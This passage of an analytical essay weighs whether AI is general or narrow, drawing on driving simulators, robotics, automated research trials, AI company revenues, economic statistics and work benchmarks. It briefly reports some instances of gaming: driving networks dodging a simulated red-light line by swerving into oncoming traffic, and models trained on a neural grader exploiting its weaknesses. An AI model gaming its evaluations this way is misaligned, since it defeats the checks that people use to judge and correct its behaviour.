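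The failures in Tartu show how much a simulator's details matter. The simulator marked a red light with a line across the lane entering the junction, and a network learned to go round the line by swerving into the oncoming lane. This accounted for about a sixth of the red-light offences the researchers examined. Most of the others happened because the test and the simulator defined running a red light differently.

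Another gap is that self-trained drivers behave differently from people. *SPACeR* (2025) names this as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads, and anchors the training to a model of human driving, much as Meta did for Diplomacy. That brings back the need for recorded data, though perhaps not from every place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving network to a new city by self-play on that city's map. *TerraZero* (2026) criticizes Gigaflow for training only on artificial maps, with vehicles that all moved in much the same way.

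### Robots

Robots have far less training data than language models or self-driving cars. In 2016, Google researchers led by Sergey Levine had up to 14 robot arms practise picking up objects, making about 800,000 attempts in two months. At that rate, a billion attempts would take about 200 years, and the arms would wear out.

Recorded demonstrations are scarce too, because someone usually has to guide the robot by hand or remote control. The company Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 in 2024 on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data, an unusually large collection at the time. A person reading 250 words a minute, at three quarters of a word per token, would need about 740 million hours to read the 14.8 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek's R1, which is 74,000 times the length of the π0 data. An hour of video and movement contains more raw data than an hour of reading but much less variety,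 since an arm that folds towels all afternoon repeats nearly the same scene.

π0 could fold laundry and clear tables, partly because it started from a network already trained on images and text. This is the most promising way around the shortage. The network gets its knowledge of what a towel is from the internet, and the expensive robot data only has to teach it how to move.

Simulation works best for skills that depend mainly on the robot's own body. In 2020 researchers at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot in a simulator, and it walked through real mud and snow, which the simulator had not included. In 2023 a drone from the University of Zurich, also trained in simulation and then corrected with a little real flight data, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots.

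The usual technique is to randomly vary the simulator's friction, weights and motor strength, so that the real world looks like one more variation. Sisask and colleagues found this essential even for moving from one simulator to another. They randomly altered how strongly each car responded to its controls, without telling the network by how much. Cars trained without this variation made no real progress in the second simulator because they steered too much or too little.

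Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking. Fingers touch things at many points, cloth bends, and small errors in the simulated friction can change whether an object slips. In 2019 a robot hand that OpenAI had trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience could turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, with an ordinary program working out which faces to turn, but it completed the hardest scrambles only one time in five. How much experience a robot needs to learn a skill depends a great deal on whether engineers can write down the physics, which is partly why walking is further along than folding a shirt.

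### Experiments in a laboratory

Laboratory science is hard to learn through practice because a materials laboratory can test only a few compounds a day, a drug trial can take years, and even experts may find the results hard to interpret.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where software plans the experiments and robots carry them out, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. This is fast for chemistry, but at that pace a million targets would take about 800 years. The following year a group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reviewed the results and concluded that the laboratory had found no new materials. They thought many of the reported discoveries were known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged than the software had assumed. The robots had done the chemical work, but the automated identification of the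 products was the weak point.

AlphaFold 2 avoided this difficulty because it trained on protein structures that biologists had already determined. Few sciences have such a record, and hardly any have a record of failed experiments.

### Research that no program can mark

Research on AI itself should be the easiest science to automate, since the experiments run on computers. Agents already do well where a program can measure the result, and in one case they beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents do when no program can score the work.

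Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in models that work on tables of data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own use, computing time for experiments and internet access. The original researchers then marked Claude's paper as conference reviewers would.

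The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one fault in the software that ran the agents. They also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

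The research itself was poor, and the two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their credit unspent. An AI reviewer that read only the finished drafts never accepted them in fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach.

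A second test on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, gave similar results. Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have marked harshly. Kirgis and colleagues think the faults were too obvious for that to change the verdict.

Blind review would have removed the bias, but it is so unreliable that a developer who submits enough papers will get some accepted. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. In 2025, an AI system submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance bar.

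Expert marking makes research judgement very expensive to practise. If each of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training had needed two days of an expert's time at $500 a day, the marking would have cost $5.3 billion. The AI reviewer might be a cheaper way to mark, because it found many of the faults that the human reviewers found. But it rejected everything it reviewed, so nobody knows if it can recognise good work. Models trained on a neural network's scores also tend to learn to exploit its weaknesses.

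The companies describe AI's part in their research more favourably. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. This is OpenAI's own estimate, and the 81-page safety document for the model does not mention the contribution. The claim and the case studies may both be right, since a project with a clear target and a measurable score is mostly engineering. But saving several weeks on a task that people had already defined is little evidence that an AI can choose the task.

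### The 2021 forecasts about science

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky both doubted that a model trained on existing papers would produce good new science. Ngo's doubt that it could find credible hypotheses looks too strong. By mid-2026 language models could propose hypotheses much like those of good researchers, though they had far more training than he was discussing. Yudkowsky's caution has held up better. AI agents could not yet turn a good hypothesis into a result that specialists accepted, and they were weak at judging evidence and abandoning bad plans.

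This does not confirm his explanation that science needs deep thought. Research judgement also has few recorded examples and very expensive feedback, which would make it hard to train whether or not it needs deep thought. One test would be to supply the missing data, for instance by recording researchers' screens through many projects from start to finish, including failed ones. If agents trained on these recordings learned good judgement in new fields, the shortage of examples would be the better explanation.

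The forecasts about narrow AI remain untested here, because the agents were general language models and nobody tried the combinations of narrow systems that Ngo had in mind.

### A lasting barrier or a shrinking one

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers behind the case studies, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), he argues that systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while working inside real organisations, and that people are reluctant to let systems learn on them when mistakes could do serious harm. He points out that AI tools for writing research summaries work better than agents that shop, because a bad paragraph does less harm than a bad purchase. On this view, automated driving is typical, with rapid early progress followed by many years of work on rare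 cases.

Ajeya Cotra asked in reply what would happen if practice on games, code and simulations made AI better at learning everything else. Narayanan agreed that substantial transfer of this kind, or truly convincing simulations, would count heavily against his view. Gigaflow partly supports the possibility Cotra raised. Its network transferred from artificial maps to tests based on real streets without further training, and its simulated driving cost far less than real driving could. But roads are unusually easy to simulate because they have painted lanes and written rules, and a few numbers can describe how each road user moves.

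Forethought argues more boldly that AI will overcome the barrier. It accepts that trained networks transfer badly and that present methods would need millions of examples of every job. But it argues that learning methods transfer well, as AlphaZero's did from Go to chess. If AI became very good at AI research, it could invent a method that learns from as little experience as a person does, and companies could then gather the data for most jobs in a few months.

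The argument's opening condition is its weak point. Forethought says that data on research judgement is much scarcer than data on coding. It also expects the first AI to match human researchers to learn less efficiently than they do, and to understand its own new inventions poorly because nobody has yet written the thousands of tutorials that explain them. Forethought thinks developers can overcome this with some delay. If the case studies are typical, the difficulty of getting practice is holding back research judgement, the skill that is supposed to make practice easier to get.

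Learning efficiently would not remove every delay either. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however little data the AI needs, and a robot that can learn from ten mistakes still has to make them. The evidence so far suggests that the barrier is shrinking fastest where engineers can write down how a domain works, such as driving or the movement of a robot's legs, and much more slowly where experts must take time to judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

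## The economic record, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earned $41 million in all of 2023 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the American economy grew at rates it had often reached before. People who think today's AI is general tend to cite Anthropic's growth, while people who think it is narrow tend to cite the growth rate of the American economy.

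The figures are not equally reliable. Government agencies publish the figures for output, productivity and jobs, and revise them as more data come in. Anthropic's sales figures come from the prospectus for its public share offering. A company is liable for false statements in a prospectus, but according to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), regulators do not vouch for the contents. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from unnamed people who have seen what it tells investors.

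### What the AI companies earn

Anthropic's revenue rose to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year for three years, but quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Four quarters at 47 per cent would still multiply revenue by 4.7.

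AI companies often quote a "run rate", which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic put its run rate at about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The September figure is close to four times the third quarter's revenue, so it seems a fair description of recent sales.

OpenAI's figures are harder to check. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second quarter, according to one unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Reports in September had put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports a revision to about $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. Annual recurring revenue was still about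 $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below the company's own outlook, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI calculates this figure by adding a yearly projection of recent product use to revenue from active subscriptions, which helps explain why it is higher than $40 billion, four times the third-quarter revenue.

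Together the two companies had sales of about $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. World output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), so their annualized sales equal slightly less than a thousandth of it. This overstates their direct share, because GDP counts only final products. If a law firm pays $1 million for Claude and sells its clients $5 million of advice, GDP includes only the $5 million.

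Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter sales by about $600 million, Nolan reports, so usage grew faster than income. Some of the demand comes from the AI industry itself. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers.

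### Adoption and investment

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. In late 2023 fewer than 4 per cent said they did. The bureau later broadened the question to cover use in any part of the business, and that change alone raised the figure. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share on the broader question had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The survey counts a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

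Large companies are further ahead. Financial Express reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the biggest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in twelve months. But five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

Spending on computing is much larger than sales. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Much of the rest runs as far as 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to a report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). These sums reflect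 what investors and managers expect, whether or not they are right.

### Output, productivity and jobs

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or just over 1 per cent in three months (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The annual rate had been 2.2 per cent in the second quarter and 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The government's first estimate for the third quarter, published a month earlier, was 3.4 per cent (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The revision raised estimated output by about 0.2 per cent, which is more than Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add in a whole year.

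Brown attributes the upward revision partly to the construction of AI infrastructure and to software. Business investment grew at a 12.7 per cent rate on the first estimate, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 per cent, as Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports. This is growth from building AI, which is different from growth produced by AI. GDP is

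Y = C + I + G + X − M

where C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. If a company buys an imported chip for $40,000, both I and M rise by $40,000 and GDP does not change. If it pays an American builder $40,000 for part of the data centre, GDP rises by $40,000. It rises by that amount whether the finished centre runs a general AI, a narrow one or nothing at all.

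Housing investment fell at a 3.3 per cent rate. Rainey says data centres displaced home building, but Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates.

Productivity is a better place to look for the effect of using AI. US output per hour grew at a 3.6 per cent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1 per cent over the year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019. Over seven years, that difference makes output per hour about 5 per cent higher. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared, and growth over the latest year was no higher than the average since the end of 2019.

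Workers' share of output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Restrepo's model of general AI predicts that this share will fall, but so does almost any account of automation, including one in which narrow machines take over particular tasks.

Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). There is more sign of an effect among people starting their careers. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have used payroll records to compare young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Their 2026 update found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but it did not find widespread displacement of workers overall. AI may not account for the whole gap, because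 software companies hired heavily around 2021 and then cut back as interest rates rose.

### From task to output

National economic totals reflect thousands of causes, so studies that follow AI from a single task to a finished product show more clearly at which stage its effect is lost.

AI often has a large effect on individual tasks. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave about 5,000 customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, and found that agents who had it resolved around 15 per cent more problems an hour. In randomised trials with almost 4,900 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those with access to an AI coding assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks.

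People are bad at judging how AI affects their own productivity. In early 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the study is still a reason not to rely on users' own estimates.

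The gains are smaller in workers' pay than on individual tasks. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to government records of their pay. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time. Two years after ChatGPT's release, any average effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 1 per cent.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the chain further for software. They reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. The formula for tasks that depend on one another shows how both numbers can be true. Let a be the share of the work of releasing software that consists of writing code. If code-writing becomes 2.8 times as productive and nothing else changes, then

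1.3 = 1 / [a/2.8 + (1 − a)]

which gives a = 0.36. So the results fit together if writing code is a little over a third of the job, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. On that assumption, free and instant code would raise releases by 56 per cent and no more, unless programmers moved to the other work or AI learned to do it. The true share could be different, because 180 per cent is the top of a range and an AI model may write more lines than a person would for the same feature.

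Anthropic's own figures follow the same pattern. According to its prospectus, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Revenue per employee rose almost fivefold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. The two comparisons cover different periods, and demand for Claude would have raised revenue per employee whoever wrote the code. Even so, the amount of code written is evidently a very poor proxy for output.

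### Tests on paid work

Two benchmarks try to measure directly how much paid work AI could do, and they give very different answers.

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which include producing a legal brief, a nursing care plan and an engineering drawing. A typical task takes a person about seven hours. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. In the first results the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in 70.9 per cent that December and GPT-5.4 in 83 per cent in March 2026.

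The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a month after GDPval, uses 240 complete projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, including animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The projects took people an average of about 29 hours. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as commissioned work. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 later raised the record to 3.75 per cent.

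The difference arises partly because the freelance projects involve far more pictures, sound and three-dimensional design than GDPval, and partly because the AI must handle more of the job. A GDPval task comes with instructions and reference files, and the result is usually one or a few documents. A freelance project fails if any essential part is missing, and common reasons for failure were files that would not open and work left half-finished. If a project has 60 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the project 5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, it completes the project 55 per cent of the time. A modest gain in reliability could therefore raise the freelance score sharply, and the models of late 2026 are much better than those that set these records. But in Epoch AI's recent trial on its own office tasks, no model met the standard Epoch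 expects of its staff, which suggests that the problem remains.

High scores on GDPval are some evidence of breadth, since a company would know if it had trained a separate system for each of the 44 occupations. But the occupations are public, so a developer can train one model on practice tasks for each of them. The freelance projects are closer than GDPval's tasks to the work employers pay for.

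### Narrow AI that earns a great deal

Several narrow systems have earned far more than chatbots, and nobody considers them general intelligence. In 2024 Google earned about $265 billion from advertising and Meta about $161 billion, roughly four times the current annual sales of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Much of that income depends on neural networks that choose which advertisement to show.

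The choice is simple to state. An advertiser offers to pay a certain price for each click, and the network estimates the chance that this person will click on this advertisement. In the basic version the site ranks advertisements by

expected income = price per click × P(click)

If one advertiser offers $2 per click and the chance of a click is 1 per cent, showing that advertisement is worth 2 cents. Another offers 50 cents per click, but the chance is 5 per cent, so its advertisement is worth 2.5 cents and is shown first. Estimating the chance of a click more accurately brings in more income from the same page.

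Advertising suits gradient descent about as well as any subject could. Each advertisement shown produces a labelled example within moments, because the person either clicks or does not, and nobody has to be paid to label it. Large sites collect billions of examples a day. Film recommendation is similar. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt reported in 2015 that recommendations influenced about 80 per cent of the hours people watched on Netflix, and estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year.

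People never treated this revenue as evidence of generality because they knew what the system did. It produces one number for each pairing of a person and an advertisement, billions of times. Its income comes from repetition, so a 1 per cent improvement on $426 billion is worth over $4 billion. Knowing this, we can learn about the advertising market from the size of the income, but nothing more about the AI.

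Language models are harder to judge because one system writes contracts, debugs programs and answers questions about rashes, and nobody can list in advance what it will be able to do. This variety makes people suspect generality, and hardly anyone would have suspected it if Claude had earned the same $17 billion from one task.

### What each observation is worth

The table applies Bayes' rule to the record. As before, each row starts from even odds and the probabilities are illustrative.

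| Observation | Probability if AI is narrow | Probability if AI is general | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue grows about tenfold a year | 0.30 | 0.45 | 60 per cent general |
| People use the same models in a wide range of occupations | 0.30 | 0.60 | 67 per cent general |
| US growth stays within its usual range | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54 per cent narrow |
| Unemployment stays at about 4 per cent | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58 per cent narrow |
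| The best agents complete under 5 per cent of freelance projects | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92 per cent narrow |

The first four rows barely change the odds. Multiplying them together would give 65 per cent in favour of general AI, but they are not independent. Revenue and the spread of use come from the same products, and growth and unemployment both depend on how quickly firms adopt AI. Counting only the stronger of each pair gives 60 per cent. The last row is much stronger evidence, and it counts against general AI, because a general AI that was cheap to run should manage ordinary freelance work after some instruction. However, it applies only to the models tested, and the best GDPval score is about 22 times the score in that row, which is a reason not to rely on a single test.

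The record also bears on the forecasts of 2021. Christiano expected the value of the programming model Codex to start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would give at most $320 million in 2026. He was right that revenue would rise through every intermediate size, but he greatly underestimated the speed. Yudkowsky had said that a hundred-billion-dollar AI industry without general AI would surprise him only mildly. The industry is now about that size, and world output has shown no sign of leaving its trend, as he predicted. His picture of early AI adding one new ability to industries that otherwise run on human labour fits less well, since people use the models in so many occupations. Benson-Tilsen judged the significance of revenue best, since he did not take good earnings from language models as a sign that general AI was near.

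Breadth separates the two hypotheses better than the total does, and it can be measured. If s_i is the share of an AI's revenue that comes from occupation i, the effective number of occupations is

N = 1 / Σ s_i²

An AI that only ranks advertisements has N = 1, however much it earns. An AI that earns half its revenue from programming and 5 per cent from each of ten other occupations has N = 1/0.275, or 3.6, although it serves eleven occupations.

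Usage data, though a rough guide, suggest that people use AI for some tasks in many occupations but for a large majority of tasks in only a few. In early 2025 Anthropic matched conversations with Claude to a government list of the tasks in each occupation. About 37 per cent of the conversations concerned software and mathematics. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 per cent of occupations, but for at least three quarters of the tasks in only 4 per cent. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of occupations in which people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks was 49 per cent.

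Even a high N would not prove generality, because a company could pay for practice tasks in one occupation after another. The definition of general AI depends on how much experience a system needs in an unfamiliar domain. The most useful economic figure would therefore be the amount of training needed to extend a model to one more occupation. Success in many occupations would be evidence of something general if each new one took only a few weeks of ordinary instruction, but of many narrow skills if each still took millions of practice attempts. The companies know how much training each occupation takes, and outsiders mostly do not.

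### Does revenue growth show that AI is becoming general?

Some people reasonably argue that AI sales can show whether a system is general. Customers pay for useful work, and the more kinds of work a model can do, the more it will earn. If sales approached the value of all the world's office work, the system behind them would have to be able to do most of it. On this view, fast growth towards that level is already evidence of general AI.

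Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 112 between 2023 and 2025, or about 10.6-fold a year. At that rate it would pass $500 billion in 2027 and $5 trillion in 2028, and in 2030 it would exceed $600 trillion, five times the world's present output. Growth has to slow before then, and the trend doesn't show what will slow it. If a forecast of continued growth assumes that general AI will arrive, it can't be used as evidence that general AI will arrive.

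Sceptics can also point to advertising companies, whose narrow systems bring in hundreds of billions of dollars. This argument is convincing at present revenue levels but would weaken as revenue grew. A narrow system can dominate one large market, but no single repetitive office task makes up a market worth $10 trillion a year.

### Does low impact show that generality is missing?

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked on the economics of AI at OpenAI, argues that general AI would be impossible to overlook. Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, defines it as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He imagines 100 million such workers in the United States, with the number doubling each year. In a standard model, output depends on capital K and labour L as

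Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

so doubling the labour force multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or 1.59. Cunningham's draft gives a rise of only a third, which is too low on his own assumptions. Capital would then grow as well, and before long output would roughly double every year.

The usual explanation for the absence of such growth is that firms adopt new technology slowly. Cunningham calculates that growth would soon be rapid even with slow adoption. The calculation assumes that potential output doubles every year and that the economy closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate at which it would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. Starting from 1, actual output would be 1.04, 1.14, 1.38, 1.89 and 2.94 over the next five years. Growth would be 3.5 per cent in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and 21 per cent in the third.

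If this is right, slow adoption could hide a plentiful general AI for a year or two at most. But the calculation assumes that adoption speeds up in proportion to the opportunity. In the fifth year, the economy would have to add more output than it produced in total at the start, and permits, power lines and training may not expand that fast. The calculation also assumes that the hardware for hundreds of millions of artificial workers exists. By Restrepo's figures, a general AI could arrive well before that hardware does.

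Cunningham also reports a survey in which experts expected rapid AI progress by 2030 to raise growth by only about 1.5 per cent over the period to 2050, compared with slow progress. The "rapid" scenario includes AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. He finds this hard to reconcile with the standard model. If the experts are right, though, we should see ordinary growth in either case, and we can infer almost nothing from it.

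AI's low economic impact so far is therefore evidence against cheap, general AI having been widely available for several years, but only weak evidence against general AI that is recent, expensive or confined to a few companies.

### General AI as a non-event

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that general AI would have no equivalent of the first nuclear test, which everybody could identify and which had immediate consequences. No threshold in AI's abilities would have such effects, they argued, because firms have to redesign their work around a new technology, and that takes decades. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first replaced the central steam engine with one large motor and only later rebuilt the factory around many small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that if general AI is defined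 by its economic effects, we could recognise it only long afterwards.

In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that when AI takes over some of the tasks in a job, the job soon comes to consist of the others, so the measure itself would keep changing. Cotra gave the example of the share of software problems that AI solves instead of people. As programmers hand over the kinds of problems AI can solve, they are left with those it cannot, and the share stops measuring AI's ability. Occupational statistics have the same defect, since "programmer" in 2026 does not describe the same work as in 2023.

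Their account fits the record of software releases and Danish pay very well. It is hard to test with economic totals, because it predicts gradual change almost regardless of what AI can do. Cotra proposed a test that could separate her view from Narayanan's, which is whether AI companies give their own systems broad authority, such as leading teams, handling purchases and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan agreed that this would change his views substantially. Cotra worried that companies would use their best AI almost exclusively to develop better AI, so most of the effect on everyone else would come late and suddenly.

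She thinks the useful evidence will appear inside a handful of companies years before it reaches GDP. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote 90 per cent of its code contributions is the kind of figure she had in mind, but it does not show who decides what to do with the company's money and staff, which is what she proposed observing.
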